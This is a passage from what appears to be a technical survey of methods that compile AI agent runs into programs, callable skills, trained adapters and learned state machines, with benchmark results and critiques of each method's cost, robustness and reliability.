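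Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026), in *FlashScript*, tested more directly whether the ability to handle new instances comes from the trace. FlashScript is a set of instructions for turning a successful run into a Python program that calls a model at fixed points, where each call must return a particular type of value, such as yes or no. Programs that mix code and model calls in this way are called neuro-symbolic. In their example, an analyst has an agent update a workbook of rental listings every week and flag likely scams. Three techniques reduce the number of model calls:

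- Caching stores an answer from the original run along with a condition for reusing it. If the agent worked out that "LA" refers to the Los Angeles sheet, the program looks this up next time and asks the model only about names it doesn't know.
- Codifying replaces a judgement with a rule. The program could flag any listing that asks for a payment by Venmo or Zelle before a visit.
- Clubbing combines several independent questions into one model call.

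The experiment used 120 data analysis tasks from the WorkBench benchmark, generated from 12 request templates. A typical template asks for a plot if a metric has risen or fallen by more than a given percentage since a given date. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one program per template, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the queries the programs sent it. The programs were correct on every run. Haiku working as an ordinary agent was correct 89% of the time, and 97% with written instructions that Opus had drawn from the same successful run. The programs used 321 input tokens per task, compared with about 23,000 for the agent with instructions. On tasks that combined several requests, the programs were still always correct, while the agent with instructions was correct about 23% of the time.

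Opus wrote these programs from both the template and a run. Programs written from the template alone generalised well, while those written from a run alone worked on that run's instance but failed on some new ones. Adding the run to the template reduced the average number of model calls from 1.8 to 1.5 and gave reviewers a record of the agent's decisions to inspect.

This fits the AppWorld results. A compiler needs to know which parts of a task vary, and a template marks them while a single run doesn't. Several runs can partly make up for a missing template, which is useful because real users don't supply one. But a program written from a template alone contains nothing the agent learned, so its success is evidence about Opus and the template, not the agent's behaviour.

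A run can also contain mistakes that don't affect its answer. In one of the reference runs, the agent compared two totals when the request was about percentage growth. Both methods gave the same answer that time, so the run passed. The written instructions included the same mistake, and the agent that followed them scored 67% on that template, compared with 87% for the agent without instructions. Opus corrected the mistake when it planned the program with access to the template.

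### Finding which steps depend on which

Traces also contain steps whose order didn't matter. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) tries to separate these from steps that depend on each other. Its compiler, a language model following written instructions, accepts that call B depends on call A only if B uses a value that nothing except A could have supplied. It has to rule out the user's request, fixed settings, default values and every other earlier call. For example, a request for money through the payment app Venmo needs an access token, and only the login call returns one. The compiler records the evidence for each dependency it accepts. If another source is possible, it marks the dependency as suspected and doesn't use it to order the steps.

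It then sorts the arguments of every call by where their values come from:

- a constant that is the same in every trace and doesn't come from the request
- user input, such as the amount of money to ask for
- an output copied from an earlier call, such as the access token
- a value computed from other known values
- a decision that needs a language model

Only the last of these requires a model call when the workflow runs.

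The compiler built the Venmo workflow from three AppWorld traces. Removing documentation lookups and failed attempts reduced the 34 calls in the traces to 11. In two traces the agent found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends, and in the third it searched the phone's contacts. Because the traces don't show why the agent chose one source over the other, the compiler left that choice to a model.

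To test the workflow, the researchers held out each of the three traces in turn and allowed only the search methods that appeared in the other two. The workflow passed 15 of 21 checks, seven per trace, and all six failures came when they held out the only trace that used the phone's contacts. In that case it couldn't find the recipient and correctly stopped without requesting any money. But the researchers had translated the workflow into code by hand and had written rules to read the request and to make the choice left to the model. The result shows that the compiled order of steps can work on a new instance, though not how often the compiler produces a correct workflow.

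They later found that searching the phone's contacts would have worked in all three cases. A trace records only the route an agent took, so even a careful compiler can't tell from traces alone whether a branch is necessary.

The compiler refused to produce a workflow for another task, which applied the songs on a to-do list to a Spotify playlist, because the traces did not show whether the agent had added the songs or removed them. The logs had merged viewing a playlist, adding a song and removing one into a single action, and had dropped the song and playlist identifiers. Refusing was sensible, since a wrong guess would have made the wrong change to somebody's playlist. Better logging might have solved the problem without any change to the compiler.

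A simplified version of the dependency rule, run as ordinary code, also did well on 15,775 known dependencies in synthetic travel conversations. It found 94.3% of them, and 92.8% of those it reported were correct. But ruling out impossible sources still left about eight candidates on average, and the program took the most recent. When it chose among them at random instead, only 40.3% of its choices were correct. The figures therefore support taking the latest possible source of a value more than they support the strict rule. El Yadouni and Li did not measure the cost of compiling, so they can't say when a workflow would recover that cost.

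### Programs that work through a screen

AppWorld's tools return clean data, but many agents must work by looking at a screen and clicking. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) compiles a successful run by such an agent into a small finite-state machine. Each state specifies something that should be on the screen, and each transition is an action. To add a contact, the program checks that the app shows its "create contact" button, presses it, checks for the first-name box, types the name, and so on. If a check fails, the program stops and hands the task to the full agent, which continues from the current screen. If the agent succeeds, its run can become a new program. When nothing goes wrong, the program needs no model calls between steps, and on a set of web tasks it ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent.

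These checks can be weak. The contact program that Li prints confirms that the first name has been entered by checking that the last-name box is visible, which would be true even if the first-name box were empty. On a set of 15 phone tasks, removing the checks reduced the number completed by an average of only 0.67 over three paired comparisons. Testing each new program before storing it mattered more. PreAct resets the environment, runs the program from the start and keeps it only if the benchmark's own evaluator confirms that the task is done. This increased the number of tasks completed by between 1.75 and 2.6 on sets of 6 to 15. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no such evaluator, and running a program twice might send an email or make a payment twice.

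Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, keep some model calls in the program so that it depends less on the exact screen layout. For example, the program may say to click the "Submit" button, and a vision model finds the button each time. Other calls check whether the screen meets a condition, such as whether a menu is open. The researchers convert one agent run into a program and test the program repeatedly. If models acting as judges find a failure, the agent carries on from that point, and a coding model uses what the agent did to revise the program.

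The programs' main benefit was consistency. On 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 55.9% of runs but solved only 34.6% of tasks all three times. The programs succeeded in 53.6% of runs and solved 50.4% of tasks all three times. With Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, the agent succeeded in 74.1% of runs and solved 68.4% of tasks all three times, compared with 72.9% and 72.0% for the programs. These programs cost 217 times less to run than the agent. Across all settings tested, a program paid for itself after 3 to 27 runs.

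Those programs ran on the same tasks they were built from. In a harder test, Suh and colleagues built programs from variants of a task and tried them on the original, which they had held out. The programs succeeded in all three attempts on 55% of tasks when details such as file names differed, and on 60% when the starting state differed. An adapted version of *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which also turns agent runs into scripts, scored 37.5% and 51.4%. So even the better method's programs failed at least once on 40% or more of tasks closely related to those they were built from.

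Long tasks were harder still. On OSWorld-V2, whose tasks take skilled people more than an hour on average, the programs completed 16.8% of tasks in all three attempts, while the agent completed 22.4%. The agent's runs averaged 158 steps and the programs averaged 970 lines. The researchers attribute the programs' lower score to information lost in converting the runs into code. Compiling therefore currently works best on short, repetitive tasks, where an agent's mistakes do the least harm.

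### The same rules as text and as code

All these systems assume that code will carry out a known procedure better than a model reading it. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at a large Chinese logistics carrier, although its traces come from human experts, not an agent. Software recorded two auditors' screens and keystrokes as they decided whether to approve appeals about who was liable for damaged parcels. A language model drew up rules from the recordings, and the researchers revised them over eight rounds by grouping the errors by cause. Some of the rules were unwritten conventions. For instance, a comment beginning with "C:" meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability and had therefore accepted the appeal.

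On 993 real appeal cases, Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules in its prompt was right 69.8% of the time. A Python program based on the same rules was right 79.6% of the time without calling a model. Approving every appeal would have been right 74.6% of the time, so only the program beat this trivial strategy.

The ten-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of using code, because the team kept adding to the program during 22 days of use. The program's advantage disappeared on a separate set of 139 cases, where it scored 74.1%, Opus with the rules 77.2%, and Opus without rules 82.7%. The program approves every case that its rules don't settle, which suits a workload where about three-quarters of appeals succeed. Much of what it captured was probably the usual mix of cases, not the experts' judgement. The auditors could also see the system's recommendation before deciding, which may have inflated its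 measured accuracy in use.

### When the task or the interface changes

One objection to compiled programs is that they break as soon as something changes. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this on 355 tasks in three web systems. It kept the tasks the same but switched to another version or theme of the site, altered the page's layout and labels, or added pop-ups that blocked the next click. Procedures learned on the original sites succeeded less often after the changes, and pop-ups reduced success the most. A repair tool can update a stored program when a button gets a new label, but it can't prepare the program for an interruption that might appear at any step. Something therefore has to check the page while the program runs.

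Ordinary website changes may be manageable. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes Python programs that fetch answers from live websites. About 5% needed repair during the evaluation period, and a repair agent fixed them all. But repair began only when a program crashed, returned nothing or gave an obviously invalid answer, so a program that fetched a plausible figure from the wrong part of a page would have gone unnoticed. El Yadouni and Li identify the same danger in their own method, since an agent that reads the documentation on every run can adjust when a tool changes, but a workflow without those lookups may keep running and do the wrong thing.

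Repairs also reduce the savings from compiling. Compiling the alarm workflow cost 4.1 cents, not counting the traces, and each run saves about 0.15 cents. If an update to the alarm app meant compiling the workflow again, the new version would need about 27 runs to break even. For someone who runs it once a week, that would take about half a year without another such update.

Handing the task back to an agent keeps the success rate up but loses the token savings. On 12 web tasks, PreAct tested each program before storing it and rejected about 83%, mostly because they read values from pages that had changed. The agent solved an average of 7.25 tasks on the first attempt. On the second, the system solved 2 without a fallback and 6.25 when it could start the agent afresh. The second attempt with the fallback used about 65,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for the first, so compiling increased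 token use on these tasks without improving the success rate.

A fallback also works only if the system detects when it is needed. In *AUTO*, a guard compares the text of each new input with inputs the program has already seen, and sends unfamiliar ones to the agent. Jaber and Jaber tested it on 300 support tickets, with new categories appearing three times. The program cut the total cost to less than a sixth and matched the agent's answers on 96.9% of inputs it had seen before. With a loose guard, though, 48.9% of the program's answers were wrong, without any error being signalled. Comparing text can miss a new category because its tickets can be worded much like old ones.

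Using a model as the guard helps only somewhat. Suh and colleagues had a vision model check the screen before every action that would change something. When they started programs from unexpected states, one model let through 17 of the 24 actions it should have stopped. Another let through only 6, but it also interrupted 9.4% to 25% of runs that were going correctly.

Even when the program detects that it has no rule for a case, passing the case to a model may not help. Zha and colleagues sent the appeals that the program couldn't settle to Claude Opus 4.6 instead of approving them automatically. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on the main set of cases, 2.9 on a held-out set and 4.3 on the most recent week, because the model rejected too many appeals. García-Carrasco and colleagues propose sending requests that no workflow covers to an agent, but they haven't tested this. Their agent solved 29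 of 30 instances by itself, so it would probably be a better fallback than Opus was for the appeals. The harder part is recognising which requests a workflow doesn't cover.

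## Keeping the model in charge: callable skills

If the model stays in charge, nobody has to work out in advance which requests a stored procedure covers. The model reads the request, calls a skill for any part that fits, and handles the rest one action at a time. This suits agents whose tasks vary but share many of the same parts. For example, heating a mug and examining a book under a lamp would need separate workflows, but both start with searching for an object, so one search skill can serve both.

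A fixed sequence can also fail in the middle of a familiar task. On many flight-booking sites, typing "New York" opens a list of nearby airports. A program that fills in the city and the dates in a set order has no step for that list, while a model that looks at the page after each action can pick an airport and continue. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Agent Workflow Memory*, an early attempt to give web agents reusable procedures. The drawback of keeping the model in charge is that it has to read the descriptions of all its skills, choose the right one, and decide what to do next after every call.

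### Skills as text and skills as code

Agent Workflow Memory stored skills as text. A language model read the agent's successful runs, picked out recurring parts such as searching for a product, and replaced details like "dry cat food" with placeholders. Later prompts included the resulting workflows as guidance. On WebArena, GPT-4 completed 35.5% of tasks with workflows and 15.0% without, when both versions saw the pages in the same format. WebArena generates many of its tasks from shared templates, which makes old procedures unusually easy to reuse. On a subset with only one task per template, the scores were 33.2% with workflows and 20.5% without. In a test on another web benchmark, the agent could also call a workflow as a single action, but it did so in only 18.5% of tasks.

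*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Skill Induction, a system that tested skills written as Python functions before storing them. After a successful run, the system wrote new functions, rewrote the run to call them, and deleted any ordinary actions after the last call. The agent then had to finish the task from that point. Without the deletion, the rewritten run could end by sending the user the answer found in the first run, even if the new functions did nothing. The system added a function to its library only if a model judged the task solved, the run used at least one new function, and every call to a new function changed the page.

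With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent completed 40.4% of WebArena tasks using tested functions, 36.3% using untested text and 32.7% using neither. The testing seems to account for most of the gap between text and code. On the shopping site, untested text scored 34.8% and tested functions 40.1%. When the researchers turned the tested functions back into text and put them in the prompt, the agent still scored 39.0%. (Their ablation gives 32.6% for untested text, but in the main results that is the score of the agent without skills.)

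Skills stored as code break more easily than skills stored as text when the website changes. A sorting function learned on WebArena's shop picks an option from a drop-down menu, but Target's website opens a sidebar instead. The agent usually recognised the mismatch and didn't call the function, so leaving that choice to the model limited the damage.

Both papers used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Their libraries also had a weakness that better models don't automatically fix. Agent Skill Induction adds skills one run at a time, so near-copies pile up. When Guo and colleagues used it to build a library from 200 household tasks, they got 110 skills, while their own method, SKILL-DISCO, produced five.

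### A procedure with the details left open

Guo and colleagues start from an idealised setting with finitely many states and actions, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. A successful trace is a path through a graph of states. An agent with the whole graph could search it for a route to the goal, but a real agent has only the routes that worked before. The routes to the book and the mug share two drawers, but they are different paths, and the graph doesn't show that both are the same kind of search.

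A parameterised finite-state machine replaces those places and objects with variables. Its transition function has the form δ(*s*, *a*, θ) = *s*′, where *s* is an abstract state such as "at a closed place", *a* is an abstract action such as "open", θ gives the values of the variables, and *s*′ is the next abstract state. The household search needs only a few rules, with *l* for the place and *o* for the object:

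| Situation | Next action |
|---|---|
| No place chosen yet | Go to *l* |
| At *l*, which is closed | Open *l* |
| At *l*, which is open and doesn't contain *o* | Go to the next place |
| At *l*, with *o* in view | Take *o* |

These rules produce the first trace when *o* is the book and the second when *o* is the mug. The table stays the same length however many places the agent visits. In this account, a skill is a part of such a machine that matches many successful traces once its variables are filled in.

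SKILL-DISCO uses the machine only to define what a shared procedure would be. It never builds the machine, and instead has a language model approximate it by writing programs. The first step is to normalise each trace by rewriting it as a Python-like program. The program keeps every action and observation, including mistakes, but turns repetition into loops and specific objects into variables. It calls a language model wherever the agent's next action depended on judgement. The book trace would become a loop over two drawers, a desk and a bed. The condition "if it is closed, open it" comes from the observations, since the list of actions doesn't show which places were closed.

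The model then cuts each program into operations that each achieve one subgoal, such as finding an object or heating it. It discards any operation with only one action, because the agent can already perform single actions. If it separates finding the book from taking it, it keeps the six-action search and discards the one-action "take". A clustering stage groups similar operations from different traces.

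Before writing any final code, the model writes a specification for each group. The specification lists the skill's name, the type of each parameter, what the skill returns, what must be true before it runs (its preconditions), what should be true afterwards (its postconditions), and any side effects. For the search, a reasonable precondition is that the listed places exist. The postcondition is that the agent is standing where the object is visible or has checked every place, and the side effect is that some drawers are now open. The specification matters because the model that later calls the skill is given only its description and its result.

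Finally, the model writes the code, and SKILL-DISCO tries it on held-out tasks before adding it to the library. The household search skill that Guo and colleagues print works like this:

```
systematic_search_locations(locations, target):
    for each place in locations:
        go to the place
        if the reply contains "closed", open the place
        if the reply contains target, return the place
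    return "not found"
```

To fetch the mug, the agent could call this skill with shelf 1, shelf 2, drawer 1 and drawer 2 as the places. The skill would carry out six actions and stop at drawer 2. The agent would then take the mug, having made two decisions instead of seven. The model uses its general knowledge of where people keep mugs to choose which places to list.

The printed code also has a bug that readers can find. The word "open" contains "pen", so a search for a pen would end at the first drawer that the game reports as open. But the skill returns the game's latest reply, so a model could detect that there was no pen and search the remaining places.

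### What the skills added

Guo and colleagues tested their library on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and on half of WebArena, using the other half to build the skills. They attached it to two kinds of GPT-4o agent. ReAct reasons briefly and takes one action at a time, while CodeAct writes short programs that can contain many actions. Each cell gives the result without skills, then with them.

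| Agent | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld turns | WebArena success | WebArena turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 82.0% → 92.4% | 19.3 → 8.8 | 23.9% → 29.1% | 5.9 → 5.1 |
| CodeAct | 96.3% → 99.3% | 3.6 → 3.2 | 20.0% → 22.9% | 10.9 → 8.5 |

In the best ALFWorld result, the agent won 133 of 134 games instead of 129. CodeAct gained little because GPT-4o can write the search loop on its own. On WebArena, ReAct with skills completed 118 of 406 tasks instead of 97, but only about one turn in five used a skill, and 21.5% of skill calls ended in an error. Websites evidently offer fewer procedures that work everywhere than a simulated kitchen does.

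A bad skill library can be much worse than none. Skipping the distillation phase and making skills from each trace separately left CodeAct with 43 overlapping skills. It often picked the wrong variant, and its ALFWorld score fell to 53.0%. Leaving the five procedures as text instead of compiling them into code lowered the score by only 2.3 points (three games), although the agent then read 19,083 input tokens per game instead of 8,468. As with Agent Skill Induction, the library's content affected success more than its format did, and code mainly saved tokens.

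Guo and colleagues also gave the GPT-4o library, unchanged, to other models:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% → 91.0% | 10.1% → 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% → 98.5% | 21.2% → 23.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% → 94.8% | 18.0% → 18.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8% → 98.5% | 32.5% → 33.7% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% → 98.5% | 32.5% → 37.0% |

On ALFWorld, a 9-billion-parameter model with skills beat GPT-4o without them at about a thirtieth of the cost per game. The household skills handle most of the steps in each task, so a small model only has to name sensible places and call the right function. On WebArena, the same model gained less than three points. The 9B model's low starting score on ALFWorld, below the 4B model's, also suggests that it had trouble with something basic, such as the action format, and not only with strategy.

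### Keeping a record of what works

A skill that passes its tests can still fail in situations the tests didn't include. MACLA, the system described in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026), therefore keeps a running record of how well each procedure does. It uses an unmodified language model to split traces into procedures, each with a goal, preconditions, actions and postconditions. It describes a procedure's unknown success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and the estimated success rate is α ÷ (α + β).

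Suppose a procedure for heating food starts with both counts at 1, which means every success rate is considered equally likely. After three successes and one failure, the counts are 4 and 2, and the estimate is 67%. Another failure lowers it to 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. A procedure with counts of 40 and 20 also has an estimate of 67%, but one more failure would lower it only to 66%. The distribution reflects the amount of evidence as well as the estimated success rate. Its standard deviation is 0.18 for the new procedure and 0.06 for the well-tested one.

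MACLA chooses the procedure with the highest expected utility:

relevance × α/(α + β) × reward − risk × β/(α + β) × cost of failure + 0.1 × entropy

Relevance is the similarity between the procedure and the current situation, and risk is the share of past failures that happened in similar situations. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, so procedures with little evidence behind them score higher on it. It is about −0.36 for the new heating procedure and −1.39 for the well-tested one, which gives the new one a scoring advantage of 0.10. That advantage equals ten percentage points of success rate if a success is worth 1, both procedures are fully relevant and neither carries any risk. If no procedure scores above a threshold, the model acts without one.

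Once a procedure has at least three successes and three failures, the language model compares the situations where it succeeded with those where it failed. If heating worked when the agent was holding the food and failed when its hands were empty, the model would add "holding the food" to the preconditions. It can also insert a missing action or split the procedure into variants for different situations. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, MACLA scored 90.3% with Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that scored 0% by itself. MACLA scored 85.7% without these comparisons and 81.2% without the Beta-based choice.

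A procedure's record of successes and failures may be less reliable than it looks. In the algorithm as printed, if a procedure's preconditions don't hold, the model improvises a step instead, but the outcome still counts towards that procedure's record. A procedure could therefore build up a good record from improvised steps. MACLA's reported speed of 2,851 traces in 56 seconds on one consumer graphics card is also hard to believe, because a 7B model would have had to read and divide about 51 traces per second.

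MACLA did worst on database queries, where the agent reused procedures 51% of the time, compared with 78% on familiar ALFWorld tasks. A procedure written for one company's column names doesn't work with another's. Most queries also took only two or three actions, which left little to store.

### Reasoning moves as tools

*Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (Lei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for smaller units that may involve no outside action, such as checking a suspect's alibi in a murder mystery. Its method, ARISE, keeps the runs that reached a correct answer and has a language model label each step with the kind of reasoning it contains. ARISE then merges similar labels. For each of the most common labels, the model reads five examples and writes a tool name and instructions. A library has at most five tools.

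The tools for a task share one typed interface. For murder mysteries, each takes the story and a focus, both as text, and returns text. The agent might call `investigate_motive_and_intent` with the butler as the focus. A separate model call then receives the story and the tool's full instructions, but not the agent's earlier reasoning, and returns its findings. The agent decides which tools to call and in what order.

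Lei and colleagues tried the same instructions in different forms on five tasks, which included three kinds of story puzzle, basketball contract rules and scheduling meetings. These are the average scores:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a library | 38.8% | 68.2% |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 49.6% | 69.3% |
| Instructions as text the agent can look up | 51.8% | 66.1% |
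| Instructions rewritten as Python tools | 48.3% | 69.8% |
| Instructions run by a separate model call | 67.4% | 77.7% |

The Python tools were unlikely to work because they searched the text for keywords and patterns, and no keyword reveals where a character believes an object is. The comparison with text is more informative because the wording was identical. A model seems to follow instructions better when it receives only the instructions and the problem than when the instructions appear in the middle of a long transcript.

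The instructions also matter, but more on some tasks than others. Gemini's average fell from 78.4% to 64.2% when its tools had no instructions and had names like "helper 1". Most of that drop came from object puzzles and from meeting planning, where the score fell from 83% to 44%. But Gemini's library for meetings contains a single tool that produces the entire schedule, so that result is not evidence about combining small reasoning moves. On murder mysteries, Gemini scored 84% without the instructions and descriptive names, only three points lower than with the original tools. Over three repeated runs, ARISE clearly beat a single step-by-step answer on two of the five tasks.

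Libraries built by Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scored between 10.7 and 32.8 points higher, depending on the task, than it did as an agent without a library. The comparison doesn't include a baseline where the newer model answers step by step in one response. DeepSeek-V3 did better that way than as an agent, so some of the transferred gain may come from fixing a poor agent setup.

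### Putting the procedure in the weights

All these systems make the model read something before it acts. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, argue that an agent shouldn't keep rereading a procedure it has practised many times. They study personal assistants that handle email, calendars and documents. The strongest models run in the cloud, so using them means sending private material to an outside company, but models small enough to run at home are less reliable. Xie and colleagues therefore train a small model on each recurring kind of task, an approach they call constant-context skill learning.

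They keep the base model's weights fixed and train an adapter, a set of extra numbers that the computer loads for one family of tasks. With the adapter loaded, the model uses *W* + 2*BA* in place of each large weight matrix *W*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, while *B* and *A* at the size used here have about 0.5 million together. An adapter for Qwen3-8B has about 175 million numbers, or 2% of the model, and takes up 0.5 to 0.7 GB.

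The prompt contains the request, the current observation, the previous step and a short state block. During the mug search, the block might list the mug as the target, the two shelves as checked, and "find object" as the current subgoal. An ordinary program, the tracker, updates this block after every action. The adapter first learns to imitate the next action in expert traces. It then learns by acting in the environment, with rewards for completing subgoals and penalties for errors such as repeating a useless action.

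On unseen ALFWorld games, Qwen3-8B scored 0% with the state block but no adapter, 61.7% after imitation and 89.6% after practice. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 22.5%, 62.2% and 76.8%. The adapter learned something that the state block alone didn't provide.

However, part of the procedure is still outside the weights. The tracker is a small, hand-written state machine, and for fetching and placing an object its stages are finding the object, taking it, reaching the destination and placing it. On WebShop, removing the state block lowered the trained agent's score to 61.2%, and replacing the manual tracker and reward rules with GPT-5.4's versions lowered it to 65.8%. Xie and colleagues have reduced what the model must read, but somebody still has to write down the stages of each task.

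*Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) combines reading and training. A model reviews its own solutions to maths problems and writes a handbook of "behaviours", each with a name and a short instruction. One behaviour is to subtract the overlap when counting cases. For example, the product of two dice is a multiple of 5 when either die shows a five. Six outcomes have a five on the first die and six have a five on the second, but the pair of fives is in both groups, so the chance is (6 + 6 − 1)/36, or 11/36. With relevant behaviours in the prompt, models used up to 46% fewer reasoning tokens, with similar or better accuracy.

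The researchers then had a teacher model solve problems with the handbook and trained other models on its solutions, without showing them the handbook. These models did better on competition maths than models trained on the teacher's ordinary solutions. More accurate training data can't explain much of this improvement, because 44.4% of the handbook solutions were correct, compared with 42.7% of the ordinary ones. So far the evidence covers only mathematics, where a behaviour is a hint about reasoning and doesn't have to keep working when a website changes.

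### Cost, privacy and correction

Two of these systems ran similar small models on the same 134 unseen ALFWorld games, which allows a rough comparison between a library and an adapter. The token counts include input and output.

| System | Model | Success | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with full history | Qwen3-8B | 46.3% | 34,145 |
| Procedure in an adapter | Qwen3-8B | 89.6% | 2,851 |
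| CodeAct without skills | Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 29,136 |
| CodeAct with callable skills | Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5% | 10,762 |

The adapter used about a quarter as many tokens as the library but lost about 12 more games. The library also used the newer model, so we can't tell from the difference in success which method is better. The adapter saves very little money per game, because a game with the library cost only $0.00036. The imitation stage of training alone took nearly three hours on a data-centre graphics card. At $2 an hour, it would take about 16,000 games to recover that cost even if the adapter ran for free, or fewer after subtracting the cost of building the library. Training makes more sense where speed matters or where a device can't process long prompts.

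Callable skills don't always save money either. They cut the cost of ReAct by 20% on ALFWorld but raised it by 5.5% on WebArena, where reading about the skills cost more than the agent saved by taking fewer turns. In ARISE, building a library and running the tests cost an average of $3.63 per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with $1.03 for running the agent without a library.

A 9B model can run on a user's own machine, and it played almost perfectly with a library of five functions, which weakens the privacy argument for training. Private data would reach the cloud only if a cloud model built the library from the user's own traces. Guo and colleagues warn that weaker models build worse skills, so a user who wanted to keep everything local might have to accept a worse library or download one built from someone else's tasks.

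The library's clearest advantage is that people can read and correct it. A programmer could fix the pen bug by making the search match whole words, then rerun the old tests. With an adapter, nobody can find the faulty rule among 175 million numbers, so developers have to collect better examples, retrain, and test again for anything else that changed. The behaviour handbook has the same problem after training, since editing an entry doesn't change a model that has already learned from the old version. ARISE falls in between, because anybody can rewrite a tool's instructions, but a model still has to interpret them and may do so differently each time.

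## Describing the agent: state machines learned from traces

Most of the systems so far learn from successful runs, because their designers want steps worth repeating. Understanding how an agent behaves also requires studying its failures. Cho and colleagues built separate state machines from successful and failed runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. The machine for successful runs had 9 states and 16 transitions, while the one for failed runs had 25 states and 60 transitions. These counts exaggerate the difference, since 84% of the runs failed and the 16 extra states come from rare quirks in how the software parsed the logs. Still, the failed runs reveal useful information about the agent's behaviour, such as the editing loops in which many runs got stuck.

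Raw logs are also too long for anyone to read. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) presents a tool that turns coding agents' logs into graphs. The logs of the 3,973 runs it covers average 35,664 lines each, while the graphs average 35 nodes. A summary like this can reveal steps that an agent skipped. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) applies process mining to a group of agents running a coffee order system. The agent that took orders did not calculate the total, and the barista agent estimated the preparation time for 13 similar orders but not for 4 others. It is useful to know about such omissions before deciding which behaviour to reuse or forbid.

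### Building the machine

Cho and colleagues' method has four steps. First, a program reduces every message in a trace to an activity, a short label such as "search" or "edit". The labelling rules differ between datasets, but they usually keep the tool's name and ignore its arguments. For SWE-agent, the researchers grouped 175 different commands into seven categories. Combining these categories with the message type gave 24 activities.

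Second, the program puts all the traces into a prefix tree. Each distinct beginning of a run gets its own node, so runs that start the same way share a path until they diverge. Take a run in which the user reports a bug and the agent searches the code, edits a file, searches again and executes the tests:

user → search → edit → search → execute

If the log contains this trace twice, the tree is a single chain with a starting node and five others, two of which are reached by "search".

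Third, the program merges all nodes reached by the same activity. The two search nodes become one state, which can now lead to either of the steps that followed a search:

| State | Possible next activities |
|---|---|
| Start | user |
| After user | search |
| After search | edit, execute |
| After edit | search |
| After execute | none |

The merge also creates a loop, because the machine can go from search to edit and back as often as it likes.

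Fourth, the program deletes any transition that occurred only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state. (This is why the example needs two copies of the trace.) The deletion keeps one-off detours out of the machine, but it can also remove a dangerous action that happened only once, which a safety auditor would want to see. The auditor would then have to replay the original traces to find it.

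Replay fitness is the share of a trace's steps that the machine can reproduce. Suppose a new run goes user, search, execute, edit. The machine can follow the first three steps, but it has no transition from execute to edit, so the fitness is 3/4. For a set of traces, the researchers average the fitness of the individual traces.

The machine always has one state per activity, plus the starting state. More traces can add transitions but not states, unless they contain a new activity. Cho and colleagues got between 7 and 43 states on their twelve datasets because they had defined between 6 and 42 activities. The small size therefore isn't evidence that agents behave simply. It does help in practice, because each state has many observations and the estimated frequencies are more reliable.

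If runs are independent and each of SWE-agent's 51 transitions appears in at least 1% of them, traces from 693 runs give at least a 95% chance of observing every transition. The chance that *N* runs all miss a particular transition is at most 0.99^*N*, which is less than e^(−*N*/100). The chance of missing at least one of the 51 is therefore less than 51 × e^(−*N*/100), which falls to 5% at 693 runs. This bound does not cover transitions that appear in fewer than 1% of runs.

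### What the machine forgets

A state records only the last activity. The example machine accepts the sequence user, search, execute, although in both recorded runs the agent edited a file before executing anything. The machine can therefore replay runs it wasn't built from, but it can't express a rule like "edit before you execute". It also couldn't check that a customer service agent verified a caller's identity before changing a booking if the agent did anything else in between.

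How much this limit matters depends on how much earlier steps affect the next one. One way to measure this is entropy, the average uncertainty about the next activity in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For SWE-agent, the entropy is 2.16 bits without knowing any previous steps, 1.06 given the last activity, 0.80 given the last two, and 0.79 given the last three. Knowing the third activity back therefore barely improves the prediction on average. But a rare rule, such as the identity check, can matter a great deal and still have little effect on the average.

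A state machine that tracks SWE-agent's last two activities instead of only the last one could need up to 601 states, rather than 25. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) suggests a statistical test for deciding whether the extra memory is worthwhile. The test compares how well models with one and two steps of memory fit the traces, and penalises the larger model for its extra parameters. Tran-Truong and Le have so far tried the method only on simulated agents.

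### What a perfect fit is worth

The twelve datasets contain between 184 and 8,337 traces each and cover coding, websites, desktop and phone apps, customer service and teams of agents. Cho and colleagues held out a fifth of each dataset, and the machines built from the rest replayed the held-out traces with a fitness of at least 0.997. One machine replayed the runs of four different LLMs perfectly, so it may not describe the models at all.

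High fitness is easy to get, however. A machine with a single state that allows every activity at any time has perfect fitness but gives no information about the agent's behaviour. EDSM, one of the older algorithms in the comparison, merged everything into this machine because it needs examples of forbidden sequences and the logs contain none. Another, RPNI, barely merged any states on the SWE-agent traces within its two-minute limit. Its machine had 59,510 states and a fitness of only 0.646 on held-out runs.

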